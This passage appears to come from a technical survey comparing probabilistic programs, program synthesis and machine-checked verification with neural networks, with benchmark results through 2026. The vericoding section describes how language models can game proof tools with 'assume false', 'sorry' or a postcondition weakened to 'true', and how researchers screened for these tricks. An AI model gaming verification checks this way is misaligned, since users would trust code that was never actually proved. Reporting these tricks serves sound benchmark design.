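NET-VISA also takes up more of analysts' time. It increased the number of events picked up by scanning by 17.9 per cent, far more than it increased the number in the reviewed bulletin. *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (Spiliopoulos, 2025) names NET-VISA as one of two main changes that gave analysts more automatic events to review.

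NET-VISA has moved slowly towards full use. It had been proposed as the treaty's new production system by 2017, and Ali and colleagues date its operational use alongside Global Association to January 2018. Le Bras, of the treaty organisation, wrote that it would replace the older software if it earned enough confidence. In 2023 the organisation was still testing a version that ran the full pipeline (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*). *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the data centre was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard event lists and still improving the software. NET-VISA therefore appears to supplement Global Association rather than replace it.

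Neural networks have also been used in this field, at an earlier stage. Garcia, Heck and colleagues used PhaseNet, a network trained on earthquakes in northern California, to find the arrival times of waves in recordings from the treaty's stations. NET-VISA takes this kind of detection as input, so the two could be combined. A public test of NET-VISA against a neural network that groups detections into events would be more informative for the dispute, but such a test is hard to find.

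Moore and Russell's system, SIGVISA, drops the separate detection step and models the ground motion directly. Waves from two explosions at the same site travel through the same rock, so their recordings have nearly the same fine detail. SIGVISA can use this similarity to recognise a weak repeat explosion from a single station. On data from the western United States, it found three times as many events as earlier systems and reduced the average location error by a factor of four. The earlier systems the paper describes include NET-VISA and Global Association, and none is a neural network.

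### Finding objects in three dimensions

Robots need to know where objects are and which way they are turned. Researchers call this an object's 6D pose because it takes three numbers for position and three for orientation. They have used the same tests to measure how well probabilistic programs and neural networks estimate it.

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulator that arranges objects in a scene and draws the depth image a camera would record, in which every pixel holds a distance. Inference searches for an arrangement whose drawn image matches the real one. The simulator also accounts for objects often lying flat on one another, so a clear view of a box helps to locate a clamp resting on it. This adds to the search, because with *N* objects there are (*N* + 1)^(*N* − 1) possible patterns of what rests on what, which is 3 for two objects, 1,296 for five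 and about 2.4 billion for ten.

The researchers tested 3DP3 against a neural network called DenseFusion on YCB-Video, a standard set of real images of 21 household objects. A predicted pose counted as correct if the average distance between the object's predicted and true surfaces was below a threshold. With a threshold of half a centimetre, 3DP3 was more accurate for 17 of the 21 objects, DenseFusion was more accurate for three, and they tied on one. For the scissors, 3DP3 scored 75 per cent and DenseFusion 20 per cent. With a threshold of two centimetres, the two systems tied on 17 objects. The probabilistic program's advantage was therefore in fine precision, which matters more when a robot has to grasp an object than when it only has to avoid one.

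On these real images, however, 3DP3 began its search from DenseFusion's estimates. The result shows that a probabilistic program can correct a network's errors, but it provides little evidence of what the program could do without the network. A second test, in which 3DP3 started without DenseFusion, is more informative about that. It used 2,000 computer-generated images with unfamiliar viewpoints, stacked objects and partly hidden ones. At half a centimetre, 3DP3 beat DenseFusion in 18 of the 20 combinations of object and scene type, and beat a second network, Robust6D, in all 20. Both losses to DenseFusion involved an object partly hidden by another. The researchers designed this test themselves to be challenging. 3DP3 was also about 20 times slower than DenseFusion.

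*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) used no neural networks and avoided much of the delay. It builds a model of a new object from a handful of views. To interpret a scene, it first explains the depth image with one object, treating the remaining pixels as noise, then adds a second object, and so on. For each object, it starts with a coarse grid of poses, picks a promising region and divides that region more finely. If the object's two position coordinates on a table and its angle can each take 64 values, trying every combination would require 262,144 drawings. Dividing each range into four, three times in a row, requires 3 × 4³ = 192 drawings per particle. A graphics processor can score 2,048 drawings at once.

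Bayes3D tracked a moving camera at more than 100 frames per second on 25×25-pixel images and at about 14 frames per second on 200×200-pixel images. The videos were synthetic and showed a single object, and the system was given the camera's starting position.

Bayes3D was compared with neural networks on only two small tasks: estimating the angle of a mug, including when its handle was out of sight, and telling a hammer from a dumbbell partly hidden behind a box. Bayes3D reached the same accuracy with far less training data, and it held up better when the test images differed from the training images. Its object models took up 16 kilobytes, while the network for the mug took up 27.9 megabytes. But the networks were simple ones trained from scratch, and Bayes3D reports no score on YCB-Video or another standard pose benchmark. Without stronger baselines, the results are promising evidence for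 learning from little data but weak evidence about the overall gap between probabilistic programs and neural networks.

The third system, 3DNEL, described by Zhou and colleagues, shows most clearly what networks contribute. It keeps the probabilistic scene model but adds features that a network called SurfEMB extracts from the colour image. These features indicate which point on an object's surface each pixel probably shows. On YCB-Video, 3DNEL scored 84.85 per cent, against 80.00 per cent for SurfEMB's own method, which uses the same trained networks. It also made fewer than half as many large errors, partly because it models the whole scene at once. When two similar clamps were in view, SurfEMB placed both predictions on the same clamp, while 3DNEL located each one correctly. When the researchers removed the colour features from the scoring step, 3DNEL's score fell to 61.57 per cent.

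GDRNPP, a neural method from the same period, scored 90.6 per cent, although Zhou and colleagues note that it needed extensive tuning. Later methods reached similar scores on a harder version of the task. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which systems could not train on the test objects. The systems received a 3D model of each object and had five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare.

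| System | Role of neural networks | Trained on the test objects? | Average recall on YCB-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurfEMB | Features and detection, followed by geometric fitting | Yes | 80.0% |
| 3DNEL | SurfEMB's features, inside a probabilistic scene model | Yes | 84.9% |
| GDRNPP | Main method | Yes | 90.6% |
| Co-op (2024) | Main method | No | 88.6% |
| FreeZeV2.1 (2024) | Features, followed by geometric fitting | No | 91.5% |

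The winner, FreeZeV2.1, is a mixed system. It matches neural features of the image with features of the 3D model, then repeatedly fits a pose to a few matches and keeps the poses that agree best with the rest. The pose fitting is explicit geometry that a person can follow, but it doesn't assign probabilities to whole scenes. FreeZeV2.1 is also slow, averaging about 25 seconds per image across the competition's seven datasets, compared with 0.8 seconds for Co-op. 3DNEL takes about a second per object, or roughly five seconds for a typical YCB-Video image, on different hardware.

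Between 2021 and 2024, the best probabilistic programs went from outscoring the networks they were tested against to trailing the leaders by several points, even though they relied on networks for their best scores. This doesn't prove that the approach has reached a limit, since far fewer researchers work on it than on neural networks. It is also unclear how a network-free system would score today, because Bayes3D has no published score on the benchmark.

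### Learning from few examples

Supporters of probabilistic programs have long argued that these programs learn from fewer examples than neural networks do. The classic evidence is *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015), which used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Its system, Bayesian Program Learning, treats each character as a small program that draws pen strokes. After seeing one example of a new character, the system had to pick out another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent for the better of two neural networks.

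The probabilistic system learned from recordings of pen movements and the networks learned from finished images, so their inputs were not quite equal. *The Omniglot challenge*, a review by the same researchers four years later, reported notable progress by neural networks on this task, much of it on easier versions. At least one network, trained on more alphabets, made fewer errors than Bayesian Program Learning. The review found less progress on the other tasks, such as drawing new characters in the style of an alphabet. Omniglot is now mostly of historical interest. It shows that a good model of how data arise can replace a great many examples, and that networks can later close much of the gap with more data.

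*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test, on video games. Its system interprets the screen as a set of objects and learns simple probabilistic rules for how they move and collide. The researchers gave it 10,000 steps to learn each of ten small games and compared it with two neural systems, including DreamerV3, which learns to predict a game and practises inside its own predictions. AXIOM did better than both on most of the games. But most of the researchers work for VERSES, which sells software based on this approach, and they created the games for the study. The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions, because they contain a few plain shapes that move in regular ways. Ten thousand steps is a very short training run for DreamerV3, so the result concerns speed of learning and does not show which system would play better after a long run.

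### What the programmer has to supply

All of these systems do well when somebody already understands how the data arise. Bayes3D needs only a few views of a mug because its programmers have already specified how cameras, solid objects and tables work. A network has to learn much of this from examples. The same knowledge helps when the task changes. Zhou and colleagues adapted 3DNEL to video by specifying that the objects stay still while the camera moves. Its average score over 12 videos rose from about 84 to 95 per cent without retraining, although the system received the correct poses for the first frame.

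A second advantage is calibrated uncertainty. A system is calibrated if the things it rates as 80 per cent likely turn out to be true about 80 per cent of the time. If a mug's handle is hidden, 3DNEL gives similar probabilities to a range of angles, and a robot could then decide to look from another side before reaching for the mug. Networks can also output probabilities, and the networks compared with Bayes3D were trained to do so. But in a probabilistic program, the uncertainty follows from stated assumptions, so a user can trace an overconfident answer to an assumption, such as the one in the earthquake example that false alarms are independent. Calibration still requires a reasonably accurate model and enough time for inference.

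The drawback of probabilistic programs is the labour of writing the model. SIGVISA combines an existing table of wave travel times, a physical model of how strongly an event shakes the ground, a formula for how each signal rises and decays, and 220 other numbers for the fine detail of each arriving wave. It fits many of these quantities to past events, but people chose its structure. Programmers also simplify models to keep inference manageable. Bayes3D assumes that every object touches the table and that none are stacked, and 3DP3 allows solid objects to overlap. Language models can now write some world models as code, but someone still has to check such simplifications.

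A probabilistic programming language in principle separates the model from the inference, so that a user writes only the simulator, but the hard cases have needed inference experts. 3DP3 introduces a special step that detaches an object from whatever it rests on and attaches it elsewhere, and proves that the step preserves the correct probabilities. A developer who switched from neural networks to probabilistic programs would need people who can do such work for each new kind of problem.

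Raw colour images are harder still, because the program has to assign a probability to everything the camera records, including shadows, reflections and worn labels. 3DP3 and Bayes3D avoid most of this by scoring only distances, and 3DNEL uses a neural network for it. Ordinary text poses the same problem more severely. Inferring what a writer meant by running a simulator backwards requires a simulator that can produce realistic sentences on any subject, and the only good ones available are language models.

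## Program search against neural networks on puzzles and spreadsheets

A person has to write the model for a probabilistic program. In program synthesis, a search procedure generates the program from only a few user-supplied examples of what it should do. Excel has included a program synthesis tool since 2013, and a series of grid puzzles called ARC has tested program search and neural networks on the same kind of task since 2019.

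### How the search works

A designer first chooses a small language of operations. Suppose a user has a column of names and wants the initial of each surname as a capital letter, so "grace okafor" should become "O". The language has four operations: keep the first word, keep the last word, keep the first letter, and change to capitals. The search runs all four one-step programs on the example, then all 16 two-step programs, and none produces "O". Three of the 64 three-step programs produce it, by keeping the last word, keeping the first letter and changing to capitals in different orders. Any of the three can then run on the rest of the column.

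With *b* operations there are about *b*ᵈ programs of *d* steps, so the search quickly becomes too large as programs get longer. The figures below are for 34 operations, the number in a puzzle-solving system called GridCoder 2. They leave out the arguments that most operations need, such as a colour, so the real numbers are larger.

| Steps | Possible programs | Time at a million programs per second |
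|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39,304 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 45 million | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 53 billion | 15 hours |
| 10 | 2 quadrillion | 65 years |

If two partial programs give the same result on every example, pruning removes one so that the search extends only the other. A neural network can also guide the search by estimating which operation is likely to come next. If the right operation is always among its top three suggestions, a ten-step search shrinks from two quadrillion programs to 59,049 (3¹⁰). But if the network gives the right operation a very low probability, the search may never reach the solution.

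DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, expanded its programming language as well as improving the guidance for its search. It solved some tasks, turned pieces that recurred in its solutions into new operations, retrained its guiding network, then repeated the cycle. New operations make programs shorter, which leaves fewer candidates to search. If a nine-step program uses the same three-step routine three times, adding that routine to 34 operations cuts the search from 34⁹ programs, about 61 trillion, to 35³, or 42,875. On text-editing problems from a 2017 synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent within ten minutes before this learning and 79.6 per cent after it. With the competition's larger computing allowance, it solved 84.3 per cent, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4 per cent.

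### Spreadsheets

The Excel tool, Flash Fill, came out of Sumit Gulwani's work at Microsoft Research. Its language extracts pieces of text and joins them. Flash Fill works out every way to build an example's output from pieces of the input, which avoids testing programs one at a time. It stores the resulting programs in compressed form, keeps those that fit all the examples, ranks them, and runs the highest-ranked one. The original method used no neural network and took a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

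Flash Fill's scope is narrow. It can turn "Paris, France" into "France", but it can't turn "Paris" into "France", because its language has no operation that looks up countries. It is also sensitive to mistakes, because a search that requires exact agreement with the examples will look for a program that reproduces a user's typing errors. In *RobustFill* (2017), Devlin, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to write programs of this kind. It solved 92 per cent of a set of real spreadsheet tasks and handled typing errors that made a highly engineered rule-based system fail entirely.

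*Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) found that off-the-shelf language models were poor at writing programs from examples. After fine-tuning, they did much better, provided that the test problems resembled the training problems. Those models are now old, and there seems to be no public test of Flash Fill against a 2026 language model. Flash Fill is still hard to replace for simple text columns because it is fast and costs almost nothing to run.

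### The early ARC results

An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. Each puzzle has a different rule. François Chollet introduced the test in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it.

Hand-built program search won the first public ARC competition in 2020. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, wrote a language of grid operations and searched for combinations that fitted each puzzle's examples. This solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) states that every approach stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, but ARC Prize's report on its 2024 competition gives 33 per cent as the best earlier score.

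By then a neural method was already ahead. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes the system that took first place in a 2023 competition and later scored 58 per cent on the private test set of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Cole and Osman fine-tuned a language model on each puzzle before it answered. They made the training data from the puzzle's own examples, treating one pair as a practice question with a known answer and rotating the grids or swapping their colours to produce many more. Cole and Osman also tried having the network write a program, but predicting the answer grid directly worked better in early trials. They still used Wind's hand-built language to generate practice puzzles.

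Other researchers had more success with programs written by language models. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This method solved about 50 per cent of a public set of puzzles. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost at $4,500 per puzzle.

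Neural networks don't need that kind of budget to beat hand-built search. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch, solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation set. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The company measured the score itself, on puzzles that anyone can download. The same design reached only about 17 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team originally built the network only to supply candidates for an evolutionary search for the answer grid.

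### Verified scores in 2026

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025 with puzzles that need more steps. It has a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and a private set for competitions, with 120 puzzles in each. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit for competition entries of $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24 per cent on the private set at 20 cents per puzzle. The table covers only the semi-private sets.

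| System | ARC-AGI-1 score and cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score and cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5%, $11.64 | 54.2%, $15.72 |
| Land's solver, February 2026 | 94.5%, $11.40 | 72.9%, $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 96%, $7.17 | 84.6%, $13.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The Opus 5 scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders had. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2. In February, Vahdati and colleagues took the steep drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of fundamental limits in every approach, but GPT-6.2's score drops by less than three points.

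The solver in the second row, from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), is the only entry in the table that relies partly on written programs. It collects up to 29 candidate answers from three commercial models, 11 from generated code and the rest from reasoning about text or images. Language models then compare the candidates and choose two. The solver beat any single model on the leaderboard when ARC Prize announced the result, but newer models soon overtook it at a lower cost.

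Hand-built search is therefore far behind on ARC, though the comparison isn't quite fair because ARC Prize, when it built ARC-AGI-2, removed or redesigned puzzles that were too easy for brute-force search.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score for each level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the system's, squared, with a maximum of 100 per cent. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes ten earns 1 per cent. These scores therefore can't be compared with the share of puzzles solved on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

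The best frontier model scored 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, and Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. Results then depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The first run cost $26,098 and the second $18,817. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists 55 games in the semi-private set, so the runs cost about $475 and $342 per game.

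By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. It gave one score per model and did not name the harness, so some of the rise since July may come from the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent with two of OpenAI's own settings. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claimed a tripling in its announcement, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

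Astra's method partly resembles program synthesis. ARC Prize observed Astra writing a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan moves. These notes are easier to read than weights, but the network's next move doesn't have to follow them.

### Puzzles unlike the training data

A high score can still depend on training with similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

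Ouellette tested this kind of recombination under controlled conditions in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025). He trained several systems on 14 simple grid tasks, such as flipping a grid or shifting its contents one column to the right. He then gave them seven tasks that combined the same operations in new ways, with ten puzzles per task and three minutes per puzzle.

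Ouellette's own system, GridCoder 2, is a search guided by a small neural network. After running each operation, it feeds the resulting grid to the network, which then suggests the next step. Ouellette mainly compared it with test-time fine-tuning, the method Cole and Osman use. To keep the training data equal, he discarded the rival model's pretrained weights and removed some of the flips and rotations that normally multiply its examples.

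| System | Success on the seven new tasks |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| GridCoder 2's network without search | 10% |
| GridCoder 1, which searches without running each step | 43% |
| Test-time fine-tuning from scratch, without the extra flips and rotations | 10% |
| Test-time fine-tuning from scratch, with them | 36% |
| Pretrained model with them, but no test-time fine-tuning | 50% |
| Pretrained model with them and test-time fine-tuning | 90% |

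The first and fourth rows support Ouellette's conclusion that search recombines familiar operations better than fine-tuning does. But in the last row, the complete neural method beats GridCoder 2. Ouellette argues that the tasks are no longer new to this version. For example, the training set has no leftward shifts, but mirroring both grids of a rightward shift produces one. The pretraining data may also have included similar operations. This is a good reason to doubt that fine-tuning teaches a network new rules on the spot, but the neural method, at 90 per cent, is still the better choice for someone who only wants puzzles solved.

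GridCoder 2 also had an advantage because its hand-written language could express every test task. Even after Ouellette expanded the language to 45 operations, it could express at most 18 of the 1,000 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, largely because it couldn't yet identify objects. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of those 18, or 83 per cent, which is 1.5 per cent of the whole set.

Hand-written knowledge has the same weakness when it is built around a language model. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness made for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game.

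### Whether a program that fits is right

Unlike a predicted grid, which answers only one question, a program applies the same rule every time it runs, and a person can read that rule. But a rule can fit every example and still not be the one the user intended. If the language for the column of names also includes "keep the second word", a program that uses it will fit any number of two-word names but return "L" for "martin luther king", where the user wanted "K".

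In a larger language, some wrong program is more likely to fit the examples by chance. Suppose each example independently rules out 99 per cent of the wrong programs. Three examples then leave one in a million, or about 45 of the 45 million five-step programs in the earlier table and about 53,000 of the seven-step ones. Real examples often overlap in what they test, so more wrong programs remain. Synthesizers usually prefer short programs for this reason, but the shortest program that fits can still be wrong.

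GridCoder 2 found a program that worked on one example but would fail on some other grids. The task was to flip a grid and shift it one column to the right, which should leave the first column black. The program never cleared the first column, because in that example the column was already black. Ouellette presents this as a more efficient solution, and for that grid it is. But if a flipped row had the colours 4, 3 and 5, the correct result would be 0, 4, 3 (0 is black), and a program that skips the clearing step would leave 4, 4, 3.

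Land ran into the same problem with language models. He first had a model judge candidates by whether their reasoning was logical. This failed because a candidate could reason logically about the examples and still miss something new in the test grid. His final system lets the judging models propose a grid that no candidate produced, and such an answer doesn't come from a program.

Someone who knows the data might read the program and notice that "keep the second word" is wrong, but Flash Fill puts only the results in the cells, so an Excel user has to check the rows instead. A synthesizer can also look for a row on which the programs that fit the user's examples disagree, such as a three-word name, and ask the user for the answer. This settles the cases already in the spreadsheet, but not rows added later. To cover those, someone has to state what the program must do for every possible input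 and then prove that it does.

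## Software with machine-checked proofs

Program verification proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input. For decades people wrote these proofs by hand, so verified software was expensive and rare. Language models, which are trained neural networks, now write both the code and the proofs.

### Proving one short function

Suppose a heating controller needs the highest of several temperature readings. Its function stores the first reading, goes through the rest in order, and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a higher one. To verify the function, a programmer adds three statements:

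- The precondition is what must hold before the function runs. Here, there must be at least one reading.
- The postcondition is what must hold when it finishes. The result must be at least as high as every reading, and must equal one of them.
- The loop invariant is what must hold before and after each pass through the loop. The stored number must be the highest of the readings examined so far.

A verification tool breaks the problem into smaller claims:

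| Claim | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| The invariant holds before the first pass | The function has examined one reading and stored it. The precondition guarantees that this reading exists. |
| Each pass preserves the invariant | If the next reading is higher, it replaces the stored number. If it isn't, the stored number is still the highest. |
| The loop ends | Each pass leaves one reading fewer to examine. |
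| The invariant implies the postcondition at the end | The function has examined every reading, so the highest so far is the highest of all. |

These four claims cover lists of any length. Testing the function on every list of just ten readings, with 100 possible temperatures each, would take 10²⁰ runs.

In Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), the programmer writes the conditions and invariants, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the program satisfies them. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the author usually writes the steps of the proof as well, and a proof checker checks each step. This takes more work, but users don't have to trust a solver, which is a much larger program than the checker.

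A program proved to meet its specification can still produce wrong results. The specification may be wrong. If a function should return the highest reading in a list, but the programmer forgets to require that the result be in the list, a function that always returns the largest number the computer can store will pass. The compiler, which translates the program into machine code, or the processor may introduce errors. The program's surroundings may also differ from what the programmer assumed. If a broken sensor reports 20 degrees in a room at 60, the function will still return the highest reading it receives, but that reading may be false.

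### Two proofs written by hand

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and how they exchange messages. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, of which the group verified 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every verified line of code. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years.

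The kernel took about 2.2 person-years and the proof about 20, including nine for tools and libraries that later projects could use. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years in total, twice the four that a standard formula gives for an ordinary kernel of the same size with no proof.

Verifying the kernel uncovered 144 defects in its code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. The kernel was also fast. An optimised version passed a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, while a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code needed 206. The proof did not cover the optimised version at first, but a later one does, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They also proved that the kernel's binary code correctly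 implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that, for any program it compiles, the machine code behaves as the original program does. The early version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, about three-quarters of which were proof. One difficult step is assigning a program's variables to the processor's storage slots. An unverified routine proposes an assignment, and a verified checker rejects it if it is wrong. The project adopted this design long before language models because checking an answer was easier than verifying the program that produced it.

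On a set of test programs, code compiled by CompCert ran more than twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, but 12 per cent slower than GCC's code at the second level of optimisation. The CompCert project calls the speed "decent but not outstanding". According to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, the slower speed puts off developers of less critical software.

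Random testing shows what those developers give up. Researchers generated random C programs, compiled them with many compilers and looked for crashes and conflicting results. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. In CompCert they found six wrong translations in a part that the proof did not cover, and two more failures because CompCert's description of the processor lacked a limit on the size of a number. They then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation, as the seL4 project notes in its discussion of testing.

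### Attacks on a helicopter

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested whether such methods could protect a whole aircraft. According to *HACMS*, DARPA's account of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, hired hackers first took control of a small quadcopter. Formal methods researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its main computer into partitions, after which the hackers could no longer break in.

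The programme moved on to Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Boeing's engineers were confident it was secure, but the hackers quickly reached the flight-control computer and took over the entire system. The researchers then rebuilt the software, using seL4 to separate the partitions, and the hackers tried for six weeks to break in again and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the camera, but they could not break out of it. They failed again when the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

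Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) adds that the in-flight attacks came from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight.

The comparison is unusually direct because the same aircraft was vulnerable before the change and resisted attack afterwards. But six weeks of failed attacks cannot rule out a successful one, and the most detailed account comes from the agency that paid for the work. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause the aircraft to fail. Software that correctly carries out every valid command will carry out those too.

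Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reports that the part of the programme that used seL4 cost US$18 million over four and a half years, including a good deal of new research.

The partitions saved some work, since nobody had to verify the camera software to keep it away from the flight controls. An engineer could confine a neural network in the same way, but the flight software could still act on the network's mistakes, as the planner could in the self-driving car.

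### Language models that write code and proof

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured how well language models can generate verified code from a formal specification, which they call "vericoding". One of the researchers is Tegmark, whose plan to replace networks with verified code came up earlier. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, about half of them new, for tasks that usually take fewer than 100 lines of code.

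In the test, a model receives a specification with blanks for the code and the proof, and fills them in. A script searches the answer for known ways of cheating, then Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the whole file. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with a limit of five attempts on most tasks.

The script is necessary because a model can satisfy a proof tool without proving anything. In Dafny it can write "assume false", from which any claim follows. In Lean it can write "sorry", which marks a proof as missing but lets the rest of the file compile. It could also change the postcondition to "true", which every program satisfies. The researchers rejected answers that used the first two tricks and prevented the models from editing the specification.

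| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

The headline results in the right-hand column are fair for a user who can pay for nine models, because the proof tool will identify any answer that works. A user with one model should expect the lower figures.

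Part of the difference between languages comes from what the model has to prove. If the heating function computed an average, it would have to add up the readings. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, but in Rust the total has to fit into a fixed amount of memory, so a Verus proof must also show that the total never gets too large. Lean scores are low, and Bursuc and colleagues think this is probably because models have seen many more Lean proofs about mathematics than about code.

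The models improved quickly. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs for which the model has to supply only the missing proof annotations, the best single model solved 68 per cent in June 2024 and 89 per cent about a year later. Several models together solved 96 per cent in the later test.

Writing verified code is still harder for these models than writing ordinary code. Bursuc and colleagues found that the models produced implementations easily but struggled with the proofs. In one set of tasks, adding a plain-English description to each specification made no significant difference.

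### From single functions to whole repositories

The low Lean scores soon became a poor guide to what models could do. In the 2025 tests, all nine models together solved 25 per cent of Verina and 8 per cent of CLEVER, two smaller benchmarks included in the larger one. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes Verina as 189 tasks from introductory programming exercises and CLEVER as 161 problems with specifications designed to prevent trivial solutions. The nine models had five attempts and little feedback, whereas coding agents can run Lean any number of times and revise their work. By May 2026, according to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), agents based on Claude Code, a general programming tool, outperformed specialised proof-writing models on both benchmarks. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also reports better results from giving whole Coq proofs to Claude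 Code than from using procedures designed for the purpose.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test. It converts 43 real software projects into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, or 63 per cent, and ten were not solved by any agent tested.

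The unsolved projects mostly required proving facts that hold across several files, such as the consistency of a communication protocol. Agents tended to prove one specification at a time instead of building the library of shared intermediate results they needed. Writing their own code sometimes helped, because they could replace a complicated algorithm with a simple one that was easier to verify. In the harder projects, though, a change in one file often broke proofs in another.

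Improving the search procedure can help as much as improving the model. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven specifications for databases that store copies of their data on several computers. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex succeeded on two. The paper's system, which builds the code and the proof together in small steps and learns from failed attempts, succeeded on all seven. It took about 6.8 hours and $106 per specification, which is roughly 200 times faster than experts by the paper's estimate.

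### A verified operating system in 102 days

The largest result so far is for xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had Claude Code write the proofs for the kernel. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote about 1.27 million of those lines, and conversion tools generated the rest.

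Its proof covers details that seL4's first proof assumed, including the startup code, the assembly code and the compiler's output. It applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a formal model of a RISC-V computer. One theorem also covers several small programs that run on the kernel. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world", unless a specified error occurs. The system might also print nothing, because the theorem only limits what can appear. The proof also does not show that one program cannot leak data to another.

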